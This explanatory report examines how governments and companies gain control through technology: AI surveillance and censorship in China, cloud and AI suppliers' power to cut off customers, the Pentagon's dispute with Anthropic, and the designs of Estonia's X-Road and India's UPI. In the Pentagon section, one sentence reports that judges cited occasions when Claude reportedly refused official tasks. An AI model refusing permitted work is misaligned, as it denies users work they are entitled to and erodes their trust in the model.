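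The Chinese government says its surveillance in Xinjiang fights terrorism, separatism and extremism, and that it targets terrorists precisely. Deadly attacks had taken place there, including the bombing of a market in the regional capital in 2014. In March 2019 the government said it had arrested nearly 13,000 terrorists in the region since 2014. Human Rights Watch objects that Chinese law defines terrorism and extremism so broadly that people can be punished for their beards or their babies' names. The app did prompt officials to look for violent recordings and for relatives of suicide bombers. But most of what it flagged had no clear connection with violence, and Human Rights Watch concluded that stopping terrorism was not a central goal.

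### Does facial recognition reduce protest?

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the strongest statistical evidence on how much protest the police prevented, which the app's code can't show. Using data from across China, it matches 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, to local police contracts with facial-recognition companies between 2013 and 2019.

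Police bought more of the technology after unrest. When unrest in a prefecture (usually a city and its surroundings) rose by roughly 18 incidents (one standard deviation), police purchases rose by roughly 0.7 of a contract in the next quarter (0.2 standard deviations). The average was 1.7 contracts a quarter.

Something else, such as rapid economic growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which can affect whether people gather but isn't controlled by the police. On a day with protests in several cities, for example, a thunderstorm might keep people at home in one of them. They used such differences to predict unrest, and found that the predicted unrest also led to more purchases. The estimated effect was nearly twice as large as the earlier estimate, although it varied with how the software randomly divided the data. Weather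 alone was a poor predictor, so the method depended on combining it with data on unrest elsewhere in China.

Measuring the effect of the purchases on later unrest was harder, because police bought most where they expected trouble. A simple comparison might have made the technology look as if it caused protests. Instead, the economists asked whether weather that favoured unrest had less effect in places where police had already bought more AI. Their main estimate is

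effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23*A*,

where *A* is the amount of AI the police had bought, measured in standard deviations above the average. With average purchases, *A* is zero and the effect is 0.92. With purchases one standard deviation higher, it is 0.69, or a quarter less. The margin of error is wide, and allows for anything from almost no reduction to about a half.

The reduction was larger, more than half, where police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, which suggests the software did more than make people feel watched. AI bought by banks, hospitals and schools had no clear effect either, so the result probably doesn't just reflect a local government's enthusiasm for technology.

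In average weather, extra police AI made almost no difference to unrest. It seems to have stopped some surges in protest without making places calmer in general. Although the police couldn't control the weather, they did control their earlier AI purchases, so other differences between places could still explain part of the result. Censorship also makes news reports an imperfect record of unrest, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results for more and less politically sensitive kinds of unrest, which makes censorship a less likely explanation for the findings.

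### What the suppliers gained

The contracts also helped the companies that won them. In the two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than expected, an increase of nearly 50 per cent. About half of these were for commercial customers, though the program that sorted products by customer was right only about 72 per cent of the time.

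These companies had not been releasing software unusually fast beforehand. They also released more software than companies whose first contracts came from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The difference falls from about ten products to four after adjusting for company size and contract value. But this adjustment may remove part of the real effect, because contracts help companies partly by bringing in money.

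Police contracts also give facial-recognition companies data. Their programs need video of many faces from different angles, which police cameras supply in enormous quantities. *Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) compared companies with police contracts in places with many cameras to those with contracts in places with few. The companies with access to more data released about two more commercial products over three years. Since all the companies had police contracts, the general benefits of working for the police can't explain the difference.

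A company can use the same data, or a program trained on them, for both police and commercial products. For example, a system that learned to recognise faces in the street can also recognise customers in a shop. Work for the police could have reduced the company's commercial output by taking up its engineers' time, but the benefit of the data was larger.

Together, the two papers suggest a loop in which unrest leads police to buy AI, which helps them suppress later unrest. The contracts give companies money and data to develop better products, some of which the police can then buy. Beraja and colleagues call the possible result an "AI-tocracy", in which AI entrenches an autocratic government whose purchases keep innovation going.

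Beraja and colleagues tested the steps of the loop separately, but not whether software developed after one round of contracts suppressed protest better than earlier software. The loop can also slow down, because police have less reason to buy more of the technology if it reduces unrest, unless they want it for other purposes. The researchers don't claim that AI is the main source of China's political stability, or that repression is the main source of its AI innovation.

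### Language models and censorship

These results cover facial recognition before 2020, and the authorities have since adopted AI that can also process and generate text. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) examines newer systems in policing, courts and censorship. The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* summarises its conclusion that the Communist Party already uses language models to deepen repression. The Human Rights Foundation, an advocacy group, supported the research, according to its press release, *HRF-Sponsored Research on AI and China Featured in The Washington Post* (2025). Evidence that officials have adopted a tool does not show how much protest it prevents, and there doesn't yet seem to be an estimate for language models comparable to the one in *AI-tocracy*.

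*China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (Law, 2026) reports that the large Chinese platforms censor content by using AI to scan posts, pictures and videos, and people to judge the ambiguous cases. Law is a Hong Kong democracy activist and a critic of the Chinese government. He recounts that in September 2025, after a microphone caught Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150, a user of the messaging app WeChat joked to a colleague about immortality. The message vanished from the user's phone and never reached the colleague. A simple list of banned words could have blocked it, so the example is stronger evidence of the censorship's reach than of AI's ability.

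The central government also supervises the platforms' own software. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) explains that since 2022 large platforms have had to register recommendation systems that could influence public opinion. Later rules require human review of politically sensitive uses of generative AI. These rules increase the government's power over private companies, whether or not the software works well.

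There are two reasons to doubt that the facial-recognition results apply to language models. First, recognising a face that is already on file is much easier than predicting which of a million strangers will organise a protest. Second, language models learn from what people choose to write, which people can change more easily than their faces, even though they can wear masks.

### Learning from frightened people

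*The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, by the political scientist Eddie Yang, describes an "authoritarian data problem", in which repression makes people hide the opinions that a government wants its AI to detect. Suppose a city's residents publish 1,000 posts a month criticising the mayor. After the police arrest some of these critics, only 50 openly critical posts appear each month, while other residents use puns or say nothing. A model trained on the new posts has far fewer examples of criticism to learn from. The mayor may also mistake the 95 per cent fall in open criticism for a change in public opinion.

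Yang tested the first part of this argument with data on Chinese censorship. His summary, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), reports that AI became less accurate at censorship where there had been more censorship and repression before. Accuracy fell further in a crisis, when rulers would need the system most. A government could try to make up for the missing data with posts from freer countries. *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, which Yang co-wrote, argues that such data can improve repressive AI. Law thinks these posts help only partly, because people in China use puns and coded phrases that rarely appear on foreign platforms.

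Officials can also distort the data. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that local officials have a reason to hide incidents when ordered to keep the peace and to exaggerate threats when ordered to be vigilant. Software that combines their reports can make bad information look authoritative.

### How many innocent people to flag

Even with honest data, police have to decide how suspicious someone must look before they act. As with SAVE's search for noncitizens, most alerts will be false when the people sought are very rare. Police can set a higher threshold to reduce false alarms, but they will then miss more of the people they are looking for.

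Suppose ten people in a city of a million are planning a protest, and checking each alert takes an officer half a day.

| Threshold for an alert | Organisers found | Other people flagged | Time for 100 officers to check them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9 | 50,000 | 250 working days |
| Medium | 7 | 10,000 | 50 working days |
| High | 4 | 1,000 | 5 working days |

If police use the low threshold, the protest may be over before they finish checking the alerts, but the high threshold would make them miss six of the ten organisers. Better software would improve the results in all three rows, but police would still have to choose between them. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that this trade-off forces autocrats to alternate between harsh controls, which provoke anger, and looser ones, which let opponents organise.

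An inaccurate surveillance system can still be a powerful means of repression if officials don't mind detaining innocent people. In Xinjiang, official documents said that people "who ought to be taken, should be taken", and Human Rights Watch thinks the aim was to detain as many supposedly untrustworthy people as possible. Detainees' families had no independent court or free press to turn to.

A database and a rule about who can travel can also give officials power, without any prediction. During the pandemic, a green, yellow or red health code on a person's phone determined whether they could travel or enter public places. In 2022, people in Henan province who had lost access to their bank deposits planned to travel to a protest. Local officials reportedly misused the system to stop them, turning their codes red so that they couldn't travel.

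### Records that don't connect

China's police have been trying to link their records since about 2000, when they launched the national Golden Shield programme. The Xinjiang app suggests that they had not finished by late 2017. When the platform lost track of someone, one of the explanations officials could choose was that the person had left Xinjiang. Human Rights Watch reasons that a system connected to other provinces would already have shown this. Chinese ministries and local governments have often been reluctant to share data, partly because they lose some control over how others use it.

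The social credit system is also fragmented. Courts, ministries and local governments keep separate lists and files, mostly on whether companies follow regulations and whether people obey court orders. There is no single national score for each citizen, although foreign news reports have often described one. The best-known blacklist can stop someone who refuses to pay a court-ordered debt from buying a plane ticket. Some cities have experimented with points for good behaviour, but they wrote their own rules. The system gives officials power over people and businesses, but it is mainly a way of enforcing laws and regulations, and little of it needs AI.

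### New control, or cheaper coercion?

The Communist Party monitored people long before it had computers. Under Mao Zedong, workplaces watched their employees, officials kept secret political files, and police could detain people who left the area where they were registered to live. These controls weakened after 1979, when the growing market economy needed workers who could move. Human Rights Watch argues that the Xinjiang system let the authorities restore much of the old control while most people could still travel for work, because checkpoints could stop selected individuals without holding up everyone else. Linked records and automatic identification made this possible on a large scale, although the government could already coerce people through the police and the camps.

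Some evidence suggests that AI made this coercion cheaper. Beraja and colleagues found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying facial recognition, and that more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. In Xinjiang, however, the platform created work for thousands of officials. Law says it is unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost of domestic security. A Taiwanese institute put that cost at 1.33 trillion yuan in 2019, more than China's official military budget. AI may have made it cheaper to watch each person while the government chose to watch more people.

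Surveillance has not made China's government immune to protest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* notes that people in China still protest about unpaid wages, land seizures and corruption. In November 2022, crowds in several cities demonstrated against pandemic lockdowns by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censorship software no words to detect. The government, which was also under economic pressure, abandoned most of its restrictions within weeks. It kept its surveillance systems, and police later detained some protesters.

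## Cloud and AI model suppliers: the power to withdraw a service

Unlike the police in Xinjiang, who used a surveillance system run by their own government, many public bodies rely on cloud computing or AI models owned by a company, often a foreign one, that can stop serving them. Three disputes in 2025 and 2026 tested this power. The International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft withdrew services from an Israeli intelligence unit. The Pentagon declared the AI company Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on limits to the military's use of its models.

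### Watching a hub and closing it

A chokepoint is a supplier or system that many must use and that can refuse to serve them. Farrell and Newman (2019) explain in *Weaponised interdependence* how states can exploit one. Networks that carry money, goods or information tend to develop hubs, which have far more connections than other points. A government with authority over a hub can order it to report what passes through. Farrell and Newman call this the panopticon effect, after a prison design in which one guard can watch every cell. The government can also order the hub to refuse someone, which they call the chokepoint effect.

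Governments have used Swift, the messaging network through which banks arrange international payments, both to gather information and to deny access. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used Swift's records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 Swift disconnected Iranian banks to comply with European Union sanctions.

A government also needs laws that let it give such orders. Farrell and Newman concluded in 2019 that the United States could watch internet traffic but lacked the domestic institutions to cut other states off. It could do both in financial messaging, as long as its allies agreed.

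They were arguing against scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who expected global networks to have several hubs and dependence to become less lopsided over time. Which view fits a cloud service or an AI model depends largely on how many other suppliers there are and how quickly a user could switch.

### Why AI has few suppliers

A company has to train a large AI model before it can sell access to it, and the training costs the same however many customers it finds. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Spending on computing for leading models had been roughly tripling every year. Serving one more customer is cheap by comparison, and the same model can do many tasks, such as checking computer code or planning a holiday. Size therefore lowers the cost per customer,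 as it does with a retail chain's scheduling software.

Rising training costs reduce the number of companies a market can support. Suppose AI companies together earn $40 billion a year more than it costs to serve their customers, and each must spend $5 billion a year to keep up with the best models. At most eight companies can cover their costs. If keeping up costs $15 billion, only two can. But if the surplus also triples, to $120 billion, the market can again support eight. Korinek and Vipra thought it unclear whether costs or expected profits would rise faster.

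New companies also need chips and skilled researchers, and both are scarce. Researchers prefer to work where there are plenty of chips and strong colleagues, so a new company has to pay them more. A company with a better model than its competitors can also use it to help develop the next one, which may increase its lead.

Some cloud companies develop their own models or own shares in model developers. Google builds models, chips and data centres, Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon has invested in Anthropic. When Korinek and Vipra wrote, Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier and was developing competing models. They warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI, but noted that combining cloud services and model development can lower prices and improve quality.

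These pressures had not produced a monopoly. OpenAI had a clear technical lead in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had surpassed its original GPT-4 model. Competition then increased further. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* reports that the number of developers offering the best performance available at a given price rose from two to eight in three years, and that a developer typically stayed in this group for only a few months.

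There is less competition among the companies that supply AI developers. The OECD reports that in 2023 three companies had 74 per cent of the world's cloud market, and Nvidia had 90 per cent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that train and run most large models. Akimitsu's more recent figures, mostly for 2025, show that concentration is higher nearer the start of the supply chain.

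| Part of the supply chain | Leading share | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models, July 2026 | 19% (largest provider) | 1,150 |
| Cloud computing | 63% (three largest companies) | 1,410 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | 57% (largest company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory to processors | 90% (TSMC, in Taiwan) | 8,100 |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | 100% (ASML, in the Netherlands) | 10,000 |

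The first row comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, so its users may change models more readily than most. The cloud figures of 74 and 63 per cent come from different sources, so they don't necessarily show a decline.

Customers may also have less choice than the number of models suggests. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that competing models may run on the same company's cloud or chips. A customer who switches models after a dispute with a cloud company could therefore still be using that company's computers.

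### The prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor, in February 2025. The court, based in the Netherlands, had issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. In May, Quell (2025) reported in *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* that, according to court staff, Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Banks in Britain had blocked his accounts too.

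Microsoft replied that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's disconnection, and had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both accounts could be true, because a company can disconnect one official and still serve the rest of the court.

In February 2026 Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court, not Microsoft, had decided to end the service. Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence* reports that Microsoft later apologised for an inaccuracy in its evidence and asked the committee to correct the record. Microsoft repeated that it had been in touch with the court throughout, but that doesn't establish who disconnected Khan.

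Whoever cut off Khan's email account, the US government had power over the result, because he would almost certainly have kept the account without the sanctions. The government could reach an official in the Netherlands because his email supplier was American. Farrell and Newman had doubted that the United States could cut whole states off the internet, but sanctions law was enough to cut one person off from an online service. This didn't require AI, and Khan could replace his email fairly easily.

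A government that runs most of its services on an American cloud has more to lose. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, asked what would stop the White House from suspending cloud services in a future dispute. Milward replied that Microsoft was building more data centres in Britain, offered some services that could run disconnected for a time, and would defend its government customers in American courts. He also thought the United States had little reason to damage one of its largest exports. Local data centres protect against a broken cable, but Microsoft must obey American law wherever it keeps its computers. Going to court would help only if Microsoft won, or if a judge suspended the White House's order during the case.

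### An Israeli intelligence unit loses its cloud services

In the second dispute, Microsoft used its power to restrain part of a state. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit lacked the computers to store an entire population's calls itself, according to *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025). The system could reportedly handle millions of calls a day.

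Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report and had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. Employees and investors had been pressing Microsoft to act.

Microsoft could close this hub, but it said it had not monitored the data passing through it. Smith said investigators had examined only Microsoft's own business records, such as invoices and emails, and not the customer's data. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get without breaking its promise of privacy. The more strictly a cloud company keeps that promise, the more it depends on journalists or its own staff to learn that a customer is breaking the rules.

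The withdrawal may have changed little. The unit appears to have moved as much as 8,000 terabytes of data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, more than a month before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, a reprint of the Guardian's later story. Amazon did not comment. Israeli military officials told local media that they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability. The officials had a reason to play down the damage, but if they were right, Microsoft could refuse to store the unit's recordings and still have very little power to stop the unit from using them.

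Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* (2026) confirms that Israel's defence ministry remained a customer. In Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure* (2026), campaigners complained that the company still had not disclosed which services it had suspended.

Berger thinks companies may be a useful check on surveillance when courts defer to the security services. He also warns that nobody has settled how companies should use their power to withdraw a service, and that security agencies may stop relying on private suppliers if withdrawals become common. A company could cut off a lawful programme as easily as an abusive one, and voters can't remove its board.

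### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US military was already using Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, but the government rejected any restrictions, according to *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (Metz, 2026).

According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and his secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 27 February and 3 March 2026, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The order says they also told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even for non-military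 work. The government later told the court that the designation was narrower than this and would let contractors use Anthropic's model, Claude, for other customers, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, Anthropic sued in two courts, and they reached opposite results.

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the first designation was invalid under the law the Pentagon had used, and that it unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking publicly about how the government should use AI. She called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

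An appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought Anthropic could influence Claude because it trained the model and could in theory send updates. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude once it was in use. The judges also cited occasions when Claude had reportedly refused official tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They rejected Anthropic's argument that the law required evidence of malice.

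The second ruling is enough to keep restrictions on contractors in place. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed rulings in the government's favour in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The designation still stood when he wrote on 20 November.

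Supporters of the designation argue that an army can't safely depend on a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. Thayer (2026) makes this case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for a think tank close to the administration. Microsoft's treatment of Unit 8200 shows the worry is realistic. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it didn't meet their needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

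According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television on 20 November that refusing to buy Claude would protect the Pentagon's own systems but not those its contractors build. Contractors develop weapons, he said, and Anthropic's terms rule out weapons development and battlefield management. These restrictions are broader than the two limits Anthropic describes. His argument could justify restricting Claude's use in military projects, but not the original ban on unrelated business.

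Each side had something the other wanted. The military reportedly used Claude in the Iran war after talks had collapsed, which suggests that it couldn't replace the model immediately. The government could stop buying from Anthropic and stop its contractors from buying too. By late November, neither had made the other give way. Anthropic had kept its limits, and Michael said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for war. Anthropic could afford to refuse, since investors had just valued it at almost $2 trillion. A small company that depended on defence contracts would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

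### Can users leave?

Khan found another email provider. The German newspaper Handelsblatt reported in October 2025 that his court planned to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a German public body.

For AI, the main alternative is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware. The developer can refuse to release the next version, but it can't switch off a copy that runs on a customer's own computers. Open-weight models need not be far behind closed ones in quality. Ratings that Korinek and Vipra collected in November 2024 imply that users shown an answer from each would have preferred the top closed model to Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the two were equally good.

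Prices have fallen quickly too, and the OECD thinks open-source models have put pressure on established companies' prices. Its quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80 per cent between January 2024 and April 2026, or about half each year. The OECD adds that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, process far more text per task, so a customer's total bill can rise while prices fall.

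Many software developers already use open models. Akimitsu found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 per cent of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33 per cent for models from American companies. OpenRouter may not represent the whole market.

Microsoft has used similar arguments in its own defence, telling Britain's competition authority that AI was making competition more intense, as Crofts (2026) reported in *Microsoft rejects UK's business-software probe, citing AI advance*. Microsoft has an interest in saying so, but the evidence on AI models largely supports the claim. The evidence on cloud computing and chips is less reassuring.

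### What a downloaded model still needs

Running the largest downloaded models takes more chips than most organisations own, so many users rent computing capacity from a cloud company, which can refuse to serve them, as Microsoft refused Unit 8200. They may also have to wait for capacity, because chipmakers can't expand production quickly. Running a smaller model on an office computer avoids this dependence, but smaller models are usually less capable.

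Developers of open models also need chips to train new versions. A government that restricts chip exports can slow them down without affecting models already in use. Users who want open models that keep up with the best closed ones therefore still depend on the few companies at the start of the supply chain and on the governments with authority over those companies.

Open models can also create dependence. The OECD warns that open-source software and common standards can lead to exclusive product bundles that favour a few companies. A business that switched to an open model to avoid depending on one supplier could then find it hard to switch again.

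Competition between suppliers doesn't remove that cost. According to Marciniak, a customer may have adapted its data, working methods, security procedures and staff skills to one company's products. As in the NHS example, this lets the current supplier charge more than an equally good competitor. Suppose switching costs $500,000 and the competitor's price for a one-year contract falls from $1 million to $200,000. The most the current supplier can charge then falls from about $1.5 million to about $700,000.

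The customer saves $800,000, so falling prices help even those who never switch. But the supplier can still charge $500,000 more than its competitor, a premium that has risen from half the competitor's price to two and a half times that price because the competitor's price has fallen.

A sudden withdrawal gives a customer less time to move to another supplier than a price rise does. Unit 8200 had about seven weeks between the Guardian's first report and Microsoft's decision, and it seems to have needed only days to move its recordings. A ministry that has built its payments, records and staff procedures around one cloud could take years to move, as the NHS might with its data platform.

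## Estonia's X-Road and India's UPI: can design keep control dispersed?

Estonia's X-Road and India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) are public systems that let many institutions work together without one company owning the connection between them. Neither system needs AI to connect them. X-Road, launched in 2001, lets agencies and companies request data from each other. UPI, launched in 2016, lets people pay from almost any bank account using any approved app.

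Both designs have only partly dispersed control. Estonia's agencies keep their own records, but some have obtained data without a proper legal basis. In India, customers can choose from dozens of apps, but two of them handle 77 per cent of payments.

### One request over X-Road

Suppose an Estonian benefits office needs an applicant's address, which is in the population register. The register doesn't give the office a copy of its data. It answers one question, in steps that X-Road's *Data exchange* describes:

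1. The office's computer sends the request to the office's own security server, which is its gateway to the network.
2. That server signs the request electronically, logs it and sends it over an encrypted connection straight to the register's security server.
3. The register's server checks the request, logs it and passes it on to the register.
4. The register finds the address. Its server signs and logs the reply and sends it back.
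5. The office's server checks and logs the reply, and the official sees the address.

If any check fails, the exchange stops. A central server keeps the list of members, but no messages pass through it, and agencies can keep exchanging data for hours or days if it breaks down. According to X-Road, the two parties to each exchange store the evidence of it themselves. No operator therefore holds everyone's records in the way that BlackRock holds those of Aladdin's clients.

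The design also limits other kinds of control. The software's source code is public, so Estonia could hire someone else to maintain it. Two countries can link their X-Road systems, but according to Interoperable Europe, the link doesn't give either country's agencies access to other countries that its partner has linked to. Some central power remains, because a governing authority registers the members.

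X-Road carries more than a billion requests a year. A common estimate of the time saved assumes that one request in 20 saves somebody 15 minutes. A billion requests would then save 12.5 million hours, but the 15 minutes is not a measured figure.

### What the state can still look up

Separate storage doesn't stop an agency with access from running thousands of queries. In the opinion article *Health data and a blindfold game with citizens*, Linntam reports that Estonia's Internal Security Service made about 13,000 queries of health data in 13 months. Roughly 2,600 of these were for intelligence gathering and criminal proceedings, without the patients' knowledge or consent. He doubts that so many could fit the law's narrow exceptions.

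An official audit found much less wrong, but it covered far fewer queries. ERR News' *Agency admits providing police with health record without legal basis* reports that the health data agency checked 760 police requests and found one unlawful disclosure, of an ambulance record that police wanted for a gun licence review. The case surfaced only because someone had asked for information about such disclosures, and the police's own review had missed it. *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* (Teige, 2026) reports that the data protection authority formally warned the police on 20 November 2026 about their requests for medical information. A bill before parliament would require police to get a court order first.

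A government can override separate storage by law, as Estonia did with phone records. Each phone company held its own customers' records, but the state required all of them to collect and keep the data. Agencies kept requesting these records after a 2021 Supreme Court ruling made clear that the requirement broke European Union law. In November 2026 a court ordered the state to pay two men €150,000 each, according to ERR News (*Estonian state ordered to pay €300,000 over unlawful collection of communications data*).

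However, an institution that holds its own records can refuse to hand them over. When the Financial Intelligence Unit, which investigates money laundering, demanded customers' account statements from the bank LHV, the bank refused and went to court. It won four cases in 2026, though the unit plans to appeal (ERR News' *Court* gives the bank's version). LHV's head of compliance believed that other banks had kept handing over such data. If the state had kept all the statements in one database, no bank could have refused.

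### Letting people see who looked

Since 2017, Estonians have been able to use an online data tracker to see which agencies have looked at some of their data. X-Road's logs don't provide this automatically. *Message Logging in X-Road 7*, by NIIS, which develops the software, explains that an X-Road member can log whole messages, only their headers, or nothing. Agencies also have to connect their databases to the tracker. Connecting is mostly voluntary, and the tracker covers only 22 databases.

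Estonia's government approved a bill in November 2026 to extend the data tracker to about 300 databases, including those the police and the Internal Security Service use. People under surveillance would find out only after the proceedings had ended. The justice minister, Liisa Pakosta, said the tracker had already helped uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia moves to expand data tracker to 300 databases* (2026).

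Estonia has already made the tracker compulsory for bank data. In July 2025 the Chancellor of Justice, who independently checks that the state respects the constitution, found that agencies had been reading confidential bank data without a proper legal basis. Parliament then allowed investigators to query the data on condition that, from 1 October 2026, the people concerned could see the queries. The police and the Internal Security Service didn't have the software ready in time, so the justice ministry cut off their access (ERR News' *Ministry cuts police and ISS access to bank data register over tracker*). The security service's head argues that the law exempts its national security work (ERR News' *KAPO requests access to bank data register after shutdown*).

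The tax authority and the Financial Intelligence Unit, which had also lost access, got it back after they connected to the tracker. Losing access gave them a strong reason to comply, which agencies don't have when the tracker is voluntary.

### When security failed

In 2017 researchers found a flaw in the chips of about 750,000 Estonian identity cards, which people use to log in to public services and sign documents. An attacker with enough computing power could have worked out a card's secret key and impersonated its owner. No one is known to have done this, and the government suspended the affected cards' digital certificates until their owners updated them. Agencies still kept their records separately, but one flaw had put most of the population at risk because their cards used the same chip.

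In 2021 a hacker downloaded the ID photos of about 286,000 people from an Estonian state database. He already had their names and identity numbers, and a faulty service let him request the photos one at a time. A system that releases only one record per request can still expose much of a database if it doesn't limit the number of requests.

Separate storage also leaves each institution to protect its own data. ERR News' *Overview* reports that a pharmacy chain's loyalty programme exposed the data of more than 750,000 people, and that the company that ran it was fined €3 million for this in 2025.

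### Any app, any bank

The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), a non-profit company that the central bank regulates, runs UPI. To pay a tea seller 20 rupees, a customer scans his code with her app and enters a PIN. The app's partner bank sends the instruction to NPCI, which has her bank take 20 rupees from her account and the seller's bank add them to his. The seller can use a different app and bank. The app companies don't hold the money.

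PIB's *UPI* (2026), a government summary, reports 741 banks on the system in July 2026, and Free Press Journal's *Scan, Pay, Repeat!* reports 24.7 billion payments in November. UPI handled 87 per cent of India's payments by number in the first half of the year, but only 10 per cent by value.

Unlike X-Road, UPI sends everything through one central switch, so NPCI, which runs it, can watch or exclude its users. Until the end of 2024, NPCI limited how many people WhatsApp could sign up for payments, according to Deccan Chronicle. NPCI also has its own payment app, BHIM, so it sets rules for its competitors, as American Airlines did with Sabre. But BHIM's share is only about 1 per cent, and NPCI, as a non-profit, has less to gain from favouring it.

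The common switch makes it much easier to start a new app. Suppose 90 of a town's 100 shops accept one closed payment app and the other 10 accept a newer one. Few people will want the newer app, because they can use it in only 10 shops. If both apps join a shared system, the newer app's customers can pay in all 100.

In August 2017 one UPI app had 45 per cent of payers, according to *Growing Retail Digital Payments* (Copestake, Kirti and Martinez Peria, 2025). A competitor entered the following month and won a substantial share of customers in 2018, although merchants weren't using it. In a closed system, it would have had to win over customers and merchants at once.

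Linking networks also seems to have increased digital payments overall. When the central bank ordered payment companies to connect, a large closed app joined UPI. *Integrating Fragmented Networks* (Copestake, Kirti and colleagues, 2025) compares districts where users had been divided between the two networks with districts where most had used the same one. Monthly payments to merchants rose by about 8 rupees more per person in the divided districts, an extra gain nearly as large as those districts' previous average. The economists estimate that the link raised digital payments nationally by more than 50 per cent within a year, assuming it had no effect where almost everyone already used one network.

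### Why two apps still dominate

The two largest UPI apps are PhonePe, which Walmart owns, and Google Pay. Their shares of payments in the table come from Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline*.

| | October 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| PhonePe | 47.7% | 45.1% |
| Google Pay | 37.4% | 31.9% |
| All other apps | 14.9% | 23.0% |
| The two leaders' contribution to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index | 3,670 | 3,050 |

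The two leaders alone still put the index far above 1,800, the American threshold for a highly concentrated market.

UPI's common rules let people pay someone who uses a different app, but large apps have other advantages. UPI payments have been free since 2020, so many apps make their money by selling loans and insurance, which is easier with more customers. Customers may also stay with a worse payment app to keep its other services.

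Apps have also found ways to keep payments among their own users. Some gave merchants codes that only their app could read, until the central bank banned these. Others put their brand on shared codes, which made customers think they needed that app, or paid users to recruit their friends. About half of UPI payments are between users of the same app. If people paid each other regardless of app, and recipients were divided among the apps in the same way as payers, that figure would be only about 37 per cent, based on the apps' shares of payments in October 2024. Some of the difference may reflect which app is popular in each region.

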